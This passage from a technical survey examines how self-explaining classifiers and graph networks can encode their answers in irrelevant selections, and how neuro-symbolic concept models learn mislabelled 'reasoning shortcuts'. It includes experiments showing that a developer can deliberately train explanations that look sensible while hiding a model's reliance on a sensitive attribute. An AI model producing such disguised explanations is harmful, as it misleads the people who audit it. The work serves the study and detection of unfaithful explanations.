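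The lemma for noisy labels is weaker than Lemma 1 because it shows only that such a model exists, not that it scores better on the objective than the alternatives. Under the 0–1 loss, however, noise does not change the number of selections needed. The best classifier gives a fixed answer for each input, so one selection per class is enough to reach the Bayes risk.

### Features that decide which other features matter

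Label encoding can also leave out only part of the reason. Jethani and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If a patient's troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is the most useful further evidence. If troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. An extractor can select the scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for everyone else, without selecting troponin itself. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which test it receives.

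Lemma 2 generalises the example. Suppose a decision tree generates the labels, and each final branch uses a different set of features. The objective then favours leaving out any feature that only determines which branch applies. The proof compares an extractor that includes the branching features with one that omits them. Both allow the same predictions, but the second incurs a smaller penalty. In the example, the explanation is partly right, since the heart scan did contribute to the prediction, but a doctor who read it would not learn that troponin had mattered.

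Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial data sets with 11 random features. The sign of the eleventh feature decided which of two formulas produced the label, so that feature was relevant to every case. INVASE selected it in 41.1%, 47.2% and 37.6% of cases, and L2X in 24.3%, 31.2% and 61.5%, whereas the lemma predicts zero. They attributed the difference to imperfect training in INVASE and to L2X selecting a fixed number of features, which can leave room for one the predictor does not need. On two of the three data sets, INVASE was about one percentage point more accurate than a method that always selected the eleventh feature, so choosing between them by accuracy would have favoured the worse explanations on those two.

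*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extended the result to any feature that matters only through the range it falls in, called a switch feature. For example, if a café sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C, an extractor can select the temperature on cold days and omit it on warm ones. These methods usually replace an omitted feature with a fixed value such as zero, so the predictor can learn that this value means "warm". The paper proves that a model can omit a switch feature at least as often as the feature falls in its most common range, without predicting any worse. If the feature is symmetric and only its sign matters, the model can omit it in at least half of all cases.

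In their experiments on similar data, INVASE identified the switch feature in about 51% of cases, and L2X did so in about 58%. INVASE found 90%, 83% and 90% of the relevant features on the three data sets. Correcting only its omissions of the switch feature raised these figures to at least 99.8%, so nearly everything INVASE had missed was the switch. The researchers' proof shows that such a code exists, but they caution that training may fail to find it.

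### What trained models do

The clearest evidence that training can find a code comes from MNIST. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X with several limits on the number of pixels it could select, and kept the lowest limit at which accuracy stayed within 5% of that of a network given the full image. That limit was one pixel, with which L2X classified 96.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 97.8% for the full-image network. The researchers then gave the same pixels to EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on random subsets of pixels, which could not have learned L2X's code. Its accuracy was 11.4%, barely better than guessing among ten digits.

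The same pattern appeared in a test on detecting an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. L2X selected ten small patches of each image and was 75.0% accurate, compared with 78.0% for a network that saw the whole image. Given the same patches, the evaluator was 54.0% accurate, which is little better than guessing because about half of the X-rays showed the condition. The test set had only 300 images, so the gap between 75% and 78% could easily be due to chance, but the drop to 54% could not. Two radiologists also ranked the patches selected by four methods on 50 of the X-rays, and they placed L2X's last on average.

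The evidence from text is weaker. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier to predict a model's output from its mask alone, without any of the words. For Lei and colleagues' design, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% of the time on news articles in four categories, where chance is 25%. On another task it did no better than chance. Jacovi and Goldberg say that these results do not prove the predictors relied on the masks. A mask can also correlate with the label when the extractor isn't encoding the answer, for instance if unhappy reviewers tend to give their verdict earlier. The classifier could often predict the output from the masks of FRESH too, although FRESH trains the extractor and the predictor separately. On the Elec data set it was right 58.4% of the time for FRESH and 60.8% for the jointly trained design. Much of the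 signal may therefore not come from a code that the extractor and predictor developed together.

Poor selections can also come from poor training. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* describes a text with two sentences, one more informative than the other. If the extractor starts by selecting the less informative sentence, the predictor learns to use only that one and does badly when it receives the other. Switching would then raise the loss, so the extractor keeps its selection. In the paper's numerical example, the model stays at a loss of 2, although a loss of 1 is possible. Lower prediction error would indicate improvement in this case, but a model that encodes labels may have no error left to remove.

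### A cause that is not a reason

Suppose a clerk and a judge agree that the first page of a case file means guilty and the last page means innocent. The clerk reads the file, concludes that the defendant is guilty and sends the judge only the first page. That page causes the verdict, since the judge would have acquitted if the last page had arrived, even though nothing written on the first page counts against the defendant.

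With the single pixel in L2X and the first word of the review, as with the violet node, the prediction depends on the selection, but the selection's content has no connection with the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a "Trojan explanation", one that carries information in a way its readers would not expect. They describe a hidden sequence of predict, select and predict, in which the extractor classifies the input and the predictor repeats that classification.

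An explanation consisting of a first word or a blank pixel looks odd, but Zheng and colleagues show how to build a model whose explanations encode the answer and still look sensible. An ordinary opaque classifier first reads the whole review and classifies it. An extractor then selects the three most positive words if the result is positive, or the three most negative if it is negative, and a second classifier predicts from those three words. Training a single network to imitate both the first classifier and the word selection gives the finished model the standard design. The explanations would satisfy most readers, but they would not indicate why the opaque classifier reached its result.

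Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of what this could hide. A fictional review reads: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose "Iran" correlates strongly with negative reviews in the training data. The extractor classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", then selects "disappointed" as the explanation. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. Unlike a full stop or a blank pixel, "disappointed" does support a negative classification, but the model didn't base its prediction on that word. The explanation hides a shortcut that the model's users would probably object to.

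### Whether the explanation is faithful to the predictor

A defender of the design could reply that the explanation is only about the predictor and is accurate, since the predictor received only the first word. Jacovi and Goldberg partly agree. They call Trojan explanations faithful but "functionally useless", and blame the mismatch between how the explanation works and how people understand it.

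One problem with the reply is that L2X's 96.0% accuracy belongs to the whole model, including the extractor that recognises the digits. An explanation of the predictor alone leaves out that recognition, which is exactly what someone is asking about when they ask why the model classified an image as a 7. It would be inconsistent to count the extractor's work towards the model's accuracy but not require the explanation to cover it.

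The explanation also misleads readers about the predictor. In the first-word/last-word model, the predictor uses only the position of the visible word, but highlighting "The" suggests that the word itself mattered. An accurate explanation would be "negative, because the visible word came first", which would show readers that the extractor had already made the classification.

Zheng and colleagues use an image classifier to show that the reply sets a low standard for explanations. The classifier's last layer receives only a list of numbers computed by the earlier layers. That list is faithful to the last layer in the same sense, but researchers rarely treat it as an explanation of the prediction, because the earlier layers are opaque. If being the only input to the final step were enough, nearly every neural network would already contain an explanation of its predictions.

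The reply works if the extractor could not have made the classification. A fixed rule that always selects the first paragraph cannot encode the label, and neither can a summariser that has no access to the task. Jacovi and Goldberg knew of no model with such a summariser. Zheng and colleagues instead require that people understand how the extractor chooses, and they tested two trained models against this requirement. They replaced single words in film reviews with near-synonyms and looked at cases where the prediction stayed the same. The selection still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. Graduate students who knew machine learning then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences, and got 45 of 80 right, close to chance. People therefore could not have ruled out label encoding by watching the extractor work, though these results do not show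 that either model encoded labels.

In text and images, a model can easily encode the label in the position of the part it selects. A graph has no first or last node, so a graph model has to encode the label in the kind of node it selects, as the coloured-graph model does with violet and green nodes.

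## Graph networks: a proof and what training does

The green and violet nodes work as a code because every graph contains one of each, so the extractor can always select either one. Azzolin and colleagues (ICLR 2026) proved that such a code minimises the training objective of several published graph models. When they trained models, some developed such a code, while others gave reasonable explanations.

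### How a graph network classifies

A graph can represent a molecule, with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. It can also represent a picture, with patches of similar pixels as nodes and an edge between any two patches that touch. A graph neural network turns such a graph into a prediction in three steps, which Azzolin and colleagues set out in their standard form:

1. Each node starts with a list of numbers that describes it, such as its colour or the type of atom.
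2. In each layer, every node combines its own list with the sum or average of its neighbours' lists. After two layers, a node's list can reflect anything up to two edges away.
3. To classify the whole graph, the network adds up or averages the lists of all the nodes and computes the label from the result.

A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so renumbering the nodes leaves the prediction unchanged. The last step alone is enough to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. If each blue node contributes +1, each red node −1 and every other node 0, a positive total means "yes". For example, nine blue nodes and four red ones add up to 5.

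For images and text, an explanation shows which features mattered. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, points out that an explanation of a graph network also has to show which nodes and edges mattered, so it usually takes the form of a smaller graph inside the input. A self-explaining graph model gives each node a relevance score between 0 and 1, and the nodes with high scores form the explanation. The predictor also uses the scores as weights, so a node with a score of 0 contributes nothing to the prediction.

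### The coloured-node task in full

The data set for the coloured-node task contains 5,000 graphs. Besides the green and violet nodes, each has up to 100 red and blue ones with random edges between them. In symbols, the extractor e and the predictor g described earlier are

e(G) = the green node if red ≥ blue, and the violet node if blue > red

g(R) = 0 if R is the green node, 1 if R is the violet node, and 0.5 otherwise

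where g outputs the probability of "yes" and a tie counts as "no". The value 0.5 never occurs, because the extractor always selects one of the two nodes.

Because the green and violet nodes are the same in every graph, any accuracy above chance is evidence that the model used the red and blue nodes.

### Theorem 1

Azzolin and colleagues use the term "anchor set" for a set of single nodes, one assigned to each class, that all appear in every graph. Their Theorem 1 rests on four assumptions:

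- A fixed rule determines the label from the graph, without noise.
- The extractor's scores are all-or-nothing, meaning that each node gets either 1 or a fixed low value.
- The explanation contains at least one node.
- The data contain an anchor set.

Let φ(G) denote the correct label of graph G, and z_y the anchor node assigned to class y. By the theorem, the extractor that selects z_φ(G) and the predictor that outputs y when it receives z_y together minimize the training objective, averaged over the whole distribution, in the architectures GSAT, LRI, GMT-lin, SMGNN and CAL.

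These five have only three objectives, because GSAT, LRI and GMT-lin share one. SMGNN penalises every selected node, and also pushes scores towards 0 or 1 by penalising values in between.

CAL doesn't penalize the explanation's size. It trains one predictor on the explanation and another on the rest of the graph, and the objective rewards the second for being as uncertain as possible. A third predictor receives the explanation from one graph mixed with the rest of another, and has to predict the first graph's label. The aim is to get everything that matters into the explanation. But the second predictor can be as uncertain as possible by ignoring its input, even when that input contains every red and blue node. The code therefore brings all three terms to zero. Selecting all the red and blue nodes does too, so CAL's objective gives the relevant explanation and the irrelevant one the same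 score.

### The proof for GSAT

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, introduced GSAT as a way to select the parts of a graph that are relevant to the label. It adds randomness to the graph to block irrelevant information, and the model has to reduce that randomness wherever it needs a node or edge. They presented it as free of the usual assumption that good explanations are sparse. Azzolin and colleagues write the objective for one graph as

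prediction loss + λ Σ [ p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)) ]

The sum runs over all nodes, p is a node's score, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and r is a baseline score for nodes that do not matter. The expression in brackets measures how far a score is from the baseline. The proof has five steps.

1. A node with a score of r adds nothing, because both logarithms are log 1 = 0.
2. A node with a score of 1 adds −log r, because the first term becomes log(1/r) and the second disappears.
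3. Scores are all-or-nothing, so marking k nodes costs k × λ × (−log r).
4. The predictor compares the scores of the two anchor nodes and outputs the class of the higher one. It is always right and fully confident, so the prediction loss is zero.
5. The explanation must contain at least one node, so k = 1 gives the minimum.

For the coloured graphs, the researchers set r to 0.3 and λ to 0.1. Since −log 0.3 is about 1.20, each marked node adds a penalty of about 0.12. The penalties below use that figure for a graph with more blue nodes than red, and each of these explanations can accompany a perfect prediction.

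| Nodes marked as the explanation | Penalty |
|---|---|
| The violet node | 0.12 |
| One blue node | 0.12 |
| All 13 red and blue nodes in a small graph | 1.57 |
| All 100 red and blue nodes in a large graph | 12.0 |

In the large graph, the penalty for the violet node is a hundredth of the penalty for the full set of relevant nodes, but it is no lower than the penalty for a single blue node. The theorem shows that the irrelevant explanation is among those with the lowest penalty, not that it is the only one.

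In GSAT, only the requirement that an explanation mark at least one node excludes a model that uses all the nodes without marking any. A score of 0.3 makes a node fainter without deleting it. If every node had that score, the penalty would be zero, and the predictor could still add up the faint blue and red nodes and get the right answer. This model would have a lower objective value than the code.

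The proof also treats scores as weights, whereas in GSAT they are linked to the probability that a random draw keeps a node. If the predictor's only input were which nodes the draw kept, it would receive both anchor nodes in 30% of draws and could not determine from them which one the extractor had marked. With equally common classes, this would add at most about 0.21 to the loss (0.3 × log 2), for a total of about 0.33. The code would no longer be perfect, but its loss would still be far lower than that of marking 100 nodes.

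### Small irrelevant subgraphs

Few real data sets contain one node per class that appears in every graph, so Theorem 2 relaxes this requirement. It replaces the anchor nodes with small subgraphs, divided into one group per class. No subgraph may belong to two groups, and every graph must contain at least one subgraph from its own class's group, though which one can vary between graphs. The subgraphs may be entirely uninformative, since a graph can also contain subgraphs from the other groups.

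Suppose there is also a correct explanation for each class, and that it is at least as large as any subgraph in that class's group. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a model selecting the smallest available subgraph from the right group does at least as well on the training objective as a model selecting the correct explanation. The first model does strictly better in GSAT and SMGNN if its subgraphs are smaller than the correct explanations, while the two models tie in CAL.

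In a simple example, a different group of three atoms determines each of two classes of molecules, and every molecule contains both carbon and hydrogen. With the researchers' GSAT settings for molecules (r = 0.7 and λ = 1), marking the three atoms adds a penalty of about 1.07, while marking a single atom, carbon for the first class or hydrogen for the second, adds about 0.36.

The proof uses only the size of the correct explanation, so the result also applies to explanations that are "correct" in some other sense, such as an accurate report of a shortcut feature. If a model relies on a shortcut that spans several nodes, the penalty can favour replacing a faithful explanation of the shortcut with a smaller, irrelevant one. This matters for the X-ray example, where the faithful heat map would have alerted the radiologist.

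Theorem 2 compares two models, so it is weaker than a claim about the optimum. It also assumes that the correct explanation for each class is a fixed subgraph. That assumption fits a task where the label depends on whether a particular pattern is present, but not the task of counting red and blue nodes, where the relevant nodes differ from graph to graph.

### Swapping the explanations

Nothing ties the violet node to "yes". If the extractor selects green when blue nodes outnumber red ones and violet otherwise, and the predictor reverses its answers accordingly, the new model makes the same predictions at the same cost. For more than two classes, any rearrangement π of the class labels works:

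e_π(G) = z_π(φ(G)) and g_π(z_y) = π⁻¹(y)

The extractor selects the anchor node of a different class, and the predictor maps that node back to the original class. For ten digits, there are 3,628,800 such pairings, all with the same objective value.

Two optimal models can therefore give opposite reasons for the same prediction. A chemist who trained a model on toxic molecules might conclude that carbon is associated with toxicity, while a colleague with another such model might conclude the opposite. Azzolin and colleagues use violet to stand for a blue majority in their worked example, but green in their experiments.

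### Training a model towards irrelevant explanations

The theorems prove that certain models exist, but not that training would produce one, or even that a given network could compute the required extractor. The green and violet nodes have no edges, so they cannot receive information about the red and blue nodes from neighbours. An extractor that only passes information between neighbours would therefore give the violet node the same score in every graph. To use the code, the extractor needs another way to get this information, such as a summary of the whole graph that reaches every node.

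Azzolin and colleagues first asked whether a network could learn the code if someone wanted it to. They chose an irrelevant explanation for each class and added a term to the objective that rewards the extractor for matching it. They did this for GSAT, SMGNN and DIR, a model that keeps a fixed percentage of the nodes and falls outside Theorem 1. Besides the coloured graphs, they used three data sets:

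- MNIST digits, with patches of similar pixels as nodes. The chosen explanations were patches of background.
- 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations. The chosen explanations were hydrogen atoms for one class and carbon atoms for the other.
- Short texts, labelled as positive or negative. The chosen explanations were a comma and a full stop, which the researchers had added to every text.

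The table gives averages over five training runs, with the figures for GSAT, DIR and SMGNN in that order. The match is an F1 score, which is high only if the model marks the chosen nodes and little else. The researchers computed it on correctly classified graphs.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Accuracy, deliberate training (%) | Match with chosen explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | 100.0 / 99.8 / 100.0 | 99.1 / 99.8 / 100.0 | 99.7 / 99.4 / 99.6 |
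| MNIST patches | 94.7 / 41.8 / 89.9 | 93.8 / 94.7 / 95.3 | 93.6 / 96.3 / 94.9 |
| Molecules | 80.6 / 76.1 / 79.2 | 79.6 / 77.5 / 78.2 | 95.0 / 92.6 / 94.9 |
| Short texts | 84.0 / 84.3 / 83.1 | 82.6 / 82.3 / 82.8 | 97.2 / 95.8 / 59.2 |

The match was above 92% in every setting except SMGNN on the short texts, where the test graphs are much smaller than the training graphs. On validation texts, which resemble the training texts, SMGNN's match was 96.5%. Accuracy fell by at most two percentage points. These networks can therefore learn the code. Their extractors mark the isolated green node in one class and the violet node in the other, so information about the whole graph must reach them somehow.

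On MNIST, deliberate training made two of the models more accurate, and DIR's accuracy more than doubled. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that encoding the label in the explanation can help a model learn. The gains may also have other causes. The added term trains the extractor to classify, because the chosen explanation depends on the label. The researchers also switched off the usual penalties on explanations and allowed up to 1,500 passes through the training data, compared with 200 in ordinary training.

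The deliberate runs show that a developer who controls the training, such as a company that sells access to its own model, could produce irrelevant explanations with little loss of accuracy. Because those penalties were off, the runs do not test whether minimising the objectives in Theorem 1 leads to such explanations.

Another experiment shows that such a developer could hide a model's use of a sensitive attribute. The researchers coloured two corner patches of each digit image, with a different colour for each digit, to stand in for the attribute. They then trained GSAT and SMGNN to mark only the digit and the patches next to it. Both models classified at least 99.9% of validation images correctly, and their explanations matched the digit almost perfectly. But when the researchers gave the corners the colour of another digit, accuracy dropped to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. Random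 guessing would have scored about 10%, so the models must have been predicting the digit associated with the colour.

This is a working version of the X-ray classifier that relies on the marker while its heat map highlights the lungs. The explanations would have scored well in any evaluation that compared them with what people expect. Accuracy also fell to about 9% when the researchers blacked out the digit, and they conclude that the models relied on both the digit and the colour. The evidence that the models relied on the digit is weaker, because images without a digit are unlike anything in the training data, and that alone might have lowered accuracy.

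### What ordinary training produced

To test whether irrelevant explanations arise by themselves, Azzolin and colleagues trained the same three architectures on their standard objectives, with settings that favoured short explanations. They deleted random nodes and edges outside each explanation and rejected the explanation if any deletion changed the prediction. They also examined examples from individual runs. Two of the twelve combinations of architecture and dataset, DIR on MNIST and DIR on molecules, were too inaccurate to analyse.

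| Data | Model | Accuracy | Explanations rejected | What the explanations contained in the run examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | About one red node or one blue node |
| | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | The violet node for "no", about one blue node for "yes" |
| | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet for "no", nothing for "yes" |
| MNIST patches | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
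| | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Individual atoms such as carbon and nitrogen |
| | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | Individual atoms such as carbon and hydrogen |
| Short texts | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole text |
| | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation for one class, often common function words for the other |
| | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |

The coloured graphs are the clearest case of low error with irrelevant reasons. SMGNN was right 98.9% of the time, and in the run examined it marked both the green and violet nodes for one class and no nodes for the other. Theorem 1 excludes empty explanations, but a model can use one to encode a class just as it can use a node. If the classes are equally common, marking two nodes for one class and none for the other averages one node per graph, the same as marking one node for each class. Marking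 one node for one class and none for the other would halve that average, so a real SMGNN model could use fewer nodes than the optimum in Theorem 1.

GSAT classified all of these graphs correctly, and its explanation was roughly a single node of the majority colour. Such a node looks like a more sensible explanation than a violet one, but the penalty is exactly the same for both. A graph with a red majority usually contains blue nodes too, so one blue node does not justify the answer "yes". The explanation shows which colour is in the majority but leaves out the counting. An explanation with a high rejection rate therefore omits something the model used, but it may still be relevant.

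DIR's result is surprising because Theorem 1 does not cover it. On the coloured graphs, cutting the share of nodes that DIR keeps from 50% to 1%, which leaves a node or two per graph, lowered its accuracy by only about two points. On the texts, cutting the share from 60% to 10% caused a similar loss. A hard limit on size can evidently have the same effect as a penalty.

The contrast on MNIST is the largest in the table, but it should be read with care because SMGNN's scores sometimes collapsed to near zero, leaving no node above the 0.5 threshold. In those cases the researchers rescaled the scores within each image to run from 0 to 1, so that some nodes would count as the explanation. The model may therefore have scored the background only slightly higher, without marking it strongly. Rescaling does not affect the order of the scores, however, and that order still counts against SMGNN. A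 patch from the correct explanation had a 43.2% probability of outranking one from outside it, compared with 50% by chance and 82.5% for GSAT.

The evidence is less clear for the molecules. Nobody has a complete correct explanation to compare with, and Azzolin and colleagues say these explanations are hard to judge by inspection. The highlighted atoms are about as common in one class as in the other, and SMGNN sometimes gave the same explanation for opposite classes.

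### Why the outcomes differ

Azzolin and colleagues attribute the better cases to the randomness of training, which can lead a model to a solution with reasonable explanations even though one with irrelevant explanations would be optimal. They note that practitioners cannot control which kind of solution they get, and leave the matter to future work. Their settings suggest more specific reasons.

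One difference is penalty strength. For SMGNN on MNIST, the researchers raised the penalty on selected nodes from 0.01 to 1 and the penalty on intermediate scores from 0.015 to 1.5. They also raised both a hundredfold for the molecules. GSAT kept its ordinary settings throughout, as did SMGNN on the texts, where it selected emotional words. The gap between 99.5% and 2.4% on MNIST therefore reflects differences in both settings and architecture, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

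The task probably matters too. A single word such as "awful" can predict the sentiment of a text, so a short explanation can be informative without encoding the answer. But no single node can reveal whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. If the penalty allows only one node, every accurate model has to encode the answer, and a faithful explanation is impossible. Whoever sets the penalty is in effect assuming that a few nodes are enough, which is false for a counting task.

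GSAT's results also show that training can stop far from the optimum. On the texts, its scores were all close to 1, so it marked every word. Under the formula, the penalty for marking 20 words is 20 times the penalty for marking one comma, so the model was far from the minimum of its objective. Its rejection rate of zero doesn't show that its explanations are good, because when the explanation is the whole text, nothing remains to delete.

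Too weak a penalty causes a different problem. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (2025), Tai, Zhong and colleagues studied why models that differ only in their random seed give different explanations. They attributed the differences to explanations that contain more than the model needs, which they blamed on weak pressure to be concise. This redundancy was hard to eliminate, although combining several models reduced the harm. A designer who strengthens the penalty to remove it moves towards the conditions in which SMGNN highlighted the background. Neither paper identifies a strength that is safe in general, and the right one presumably depends on how many nodes the label depends on, which the designer may not know.

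Accuracy only roughly indicated which explanations were good. On the texts, the three models were within 1.5 percentage points of one another, yet one highlighted punctuation, another emotional words and the third everything. GSAT was the most accurate model on each of the four data sets and also had the fewest rejected explanations on each. This is only one architecture, and one of its four results came from marking the whole text, but it is still a reason not to treat accuracy and faithfulness as unrelated in practice. A penalty strong enough to ruin the explanations may also reduce accuracy somewhat, as it seems to have done for SMGNN on MNIST.

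### How far the results reach

The objective in Theorem 1 adds a penalty to prediction error. For both GSAT and SMGNN, only this penalty favours the violet node over the full set of red and blue nodes. The penalty was meant to improve explanations, but it counts nodes regardless of how they relate to the label.

The assumptions are also strong. Labels without noise are rare outside artificial data. With noisy labels and log loss, two anchor nodes would no longer be enough to encode the probabilities. Anchor nodes may be rare too. The researchers themselves added the green and violet nodes to the coloured graphs, and the comma and full stop to the texts as isolated nodes. Background patches and common atoms occur naturally, so the results on MNIST and molecules are better evidence about ordinary data, although the interpretation of those explanations is less certain.

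All the experiments used small networks, with two layers in both the extractor and the predictor, and the largest gap between good and bad explanations appeared on handwritten digits. Results also differed widely between runs, which the averages don't show. SMGNN's rejection rate on the coloured graphs had a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. The researchers dropped two runs on the texts, one because all its scores were zero and one because its accuracy was much lower.

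Azzolin and colleagues argue that the problem extends to classifying individual nodes. If the task were to decide whether each node has more red or blue neighbours, a model could still use the green and violet nodes to encode the counts. In a seminar in May 2026, they said that their insights also apply to graph transformers, which let distant nodes exchange information directly. The proof supports this for any model with the same objective. Direct exchange would also give an isolated node the information about the rest of the graph needed for the code, so a transformer might learn the code more easily than a network that relies on neighbours does, though the experiments do not test this.

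## Right answers from concepts with the wrong meaning

A violet node's color doesn't depend on the model, but the meaning of a named concept does. "Red light" is only a name that designers attach to one of the model's internal outputs, and training can give that output another meaning. The model may then predict correctly and base its prediction on the concept it reports, while the concept's name misleads readers.

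### Concepts first, label second

Neuro-symbolic predictors and concept bottleneck models both use named concepts to predict a label. A neural network called the concept extractor turns an image into values for a list of concepts, and an inference step computes the label from those values. Designers write the inference step of a neuro-symbolic predictor as logical rules, whereas that of a concept bottleneck model is learned in training, usually as a weighted sum of the concepts.

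*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the example of a self-driving car. In a simplified version, the extractor reports whether the camera image contains a red light and whether it contains a pedestrian. The rule is to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and otherwise to go. The training data pair each image with the correct action but don't label which images contain a pedestrian.

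DeepProbLog, one of the systems they study, adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that imply an action. Suppose an image shows only a pedestrian, and the extractor gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.1. If the two are treated as independent, the probability of "stop" is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. If the extractor swapped the two numbers, it would correctly identify the pedestrian, but the probability of "stop" would still be 0.91. Training rewards only the probability of the correct action, so it does not favor the accurate concept probabilities over the wrong ones.

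Marconato and colleagues call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. Formally, it is a concept distribution p_θ(C | X) for which

L(p_θ, D, K) = max over θ′ of L(p_θ′, D, K), and p_θ(C | X) ≢ p*(G | X)

L is the average log-probability of the correct labels in the training data D under the rules K. C stands for the concepts the model outputs, and G for the true concepts. The first condition means that no other setting of the network's parameters fits the labels better. The second means that C does not match G.

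The problem does not disappear with unlimited data, even though the definition refers to a training set. The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem by Yang and colleagues about the true risk. If the rules allow several concept combinations for the same label, and the extractor can represent any function, then some extractor has zero label risk and an arbitrarily large concept risk. Both risks use log loss, which grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in a wrong concept.

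### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

The car can meet four situations: a clear road, a red light only, a pedestrian only, or both. Suppose all four occur in the data, and the extractor processes the whole image at once and always gives the same report for the same situation. It can then map each situation to any of four reports, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings.

To predict every action correctly, the extractor must report a clear road as clear, but it can report each of the other three situations as any of the three combinations that imply "stop". That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings. One is the intended mapping, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. One shortcut swaps red lights and pedestrians. Another reports "red light" in all three stop situations, so when the car stops for a pedestrian, the explanation given is a red light.

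The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues gives a general formula for this count:

number of optimal mappings = Σ_α 1{ β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the data }

The sum runs over all mappings α from true to reported concepts, β is the rule, and the term is 1 when α keeps every label correct. If the data contain all combinations, each label contributes a factor of M^M, where M is the number of combinations that imply it. For the car, this gives 1¹ × 3³ = 27, which matches the direct count. The number grows quickly. If the extractor also reports green lights, which the rule ignores, and all eight combinations occur, 6⁶ × 2² = 186,624 mappings keep every label correct.

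The result changes if the extractor reads each concept from its own part of the image, so that the red-light detector never receives the pedestrian. This leaves only 16 possible mappings. On a clear road, both detectors must report nothing, or the car would stop. When there is only a red light, the red-light detector must respond, because the pedestrian detector still reports nothing. The same argument applies to the pedestrian detector, so only the intended mapping remains.

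This argument holds only if the data include images of pedestrians without a red light. If pedestrians appear only at red lights, the model can still label every image correctly with a pedestrian detector that never responds, but a car using that model would not stop for a pedestrian at a green light.

### What trained systems learn

We can't tell from the number of possible shortcuts how often training ends in one. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with two systems that turn the rules into a training penalty: the Semantic Loss, which uses a network that itself predicts the labels, and Logic Tensor Networks, which replace true and false with degrees of truth. They first used two tasks whose training data contained every combination of concepts and, for each system, kept 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly.

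On the first task, deciding whether the sum of three bits is odd, all the runs learned a shortcut. On the second, adding two handwritten digits, 96.7% of the runs with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with the Semantic Loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks learned one. When the extractor was forced to process each bit or digit separately, no runs learned a shortcut on either task.

Separate processing was not enough when the data left out some combinations. In a toy case from the 2026 overview, a model is given a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. It can read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Two more training examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would rule this out. The first fixes the value of the 5 and therefore the 4, and the second then fixes the 3 and therefore the 2.

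The larger test, MNIST-EvenOdd, used only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The table gives F1 scores, where 100 is perfect, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows the best concept score among the combinations of remedies tested.

| System | Labels (sums) | Concepts (digits) | Concepts, best remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 | 96.2 |
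| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 | 61.5 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 | 98.6 |

Random guessing among ten digits would score about 10, so a concept score of 0.2 means the Semantic Loss model must have distinguished the digits and consistently assigned them the wrong values. DeepProbLog is a less clear example of a shortcut because its label score of 85.1 is well below the optimum that the definition requires.

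The same reservation applies to BDD-OIA, a test on real driving scenes in which the model predicts four actions from 21 concepts. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Training on concept labels as well raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, so anyone choosing between the two models by their action scores would have picked the one that scored lower on concepts.

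### The same concepts on a new task

Designers often want to reuse an extractor with different rules, and a reasoning shortcut can then cause wrong predictions. Marconato and colleagues give the example of moving the car's extractor to an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If the extractor labels pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance would not stop for them in an emergency.

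All 27 mappings are equally good for the ordinary car, but not for the ambulance:

- 15 of them would make it drive at a pedestrian in at least one situation.
- 8 would never do that, but would make it stop at a red light when the road was free.
- 4 would give the right action every time.

Arithmetic has the same problem. The toy model that reads 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets their sum right, but would give their product as 18 instead of 20. In a reinforcement-learning example from the overview, an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before it reaches a door. The agent can confuse the two objects without losing any reward, and this causes trouble only when a later task treats them differently.

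Someone who needs only correct actions under fixed rules can therefore tolerate a reasoning shortcut, as Marconato and colleagues accept in their 2026 overview. The rules still hold and the labels are just as accurate. The shortcut harms people who read the model's explanations or reuse its concepts.

### Remedies and their limits

Each main remedy removes some of the 27 mappings. The counts below assume that the extractor processes the whole image, except in the last row, and that all four situations occur in the data.

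| Added to training on the correct actions | Mappings left |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 |
| Reconstruction of the image from the concepts | 6 |
| The ambulance's emergency rule as a second task | 4 |
| Concept labels for one of the three "stop" situations | 9 |
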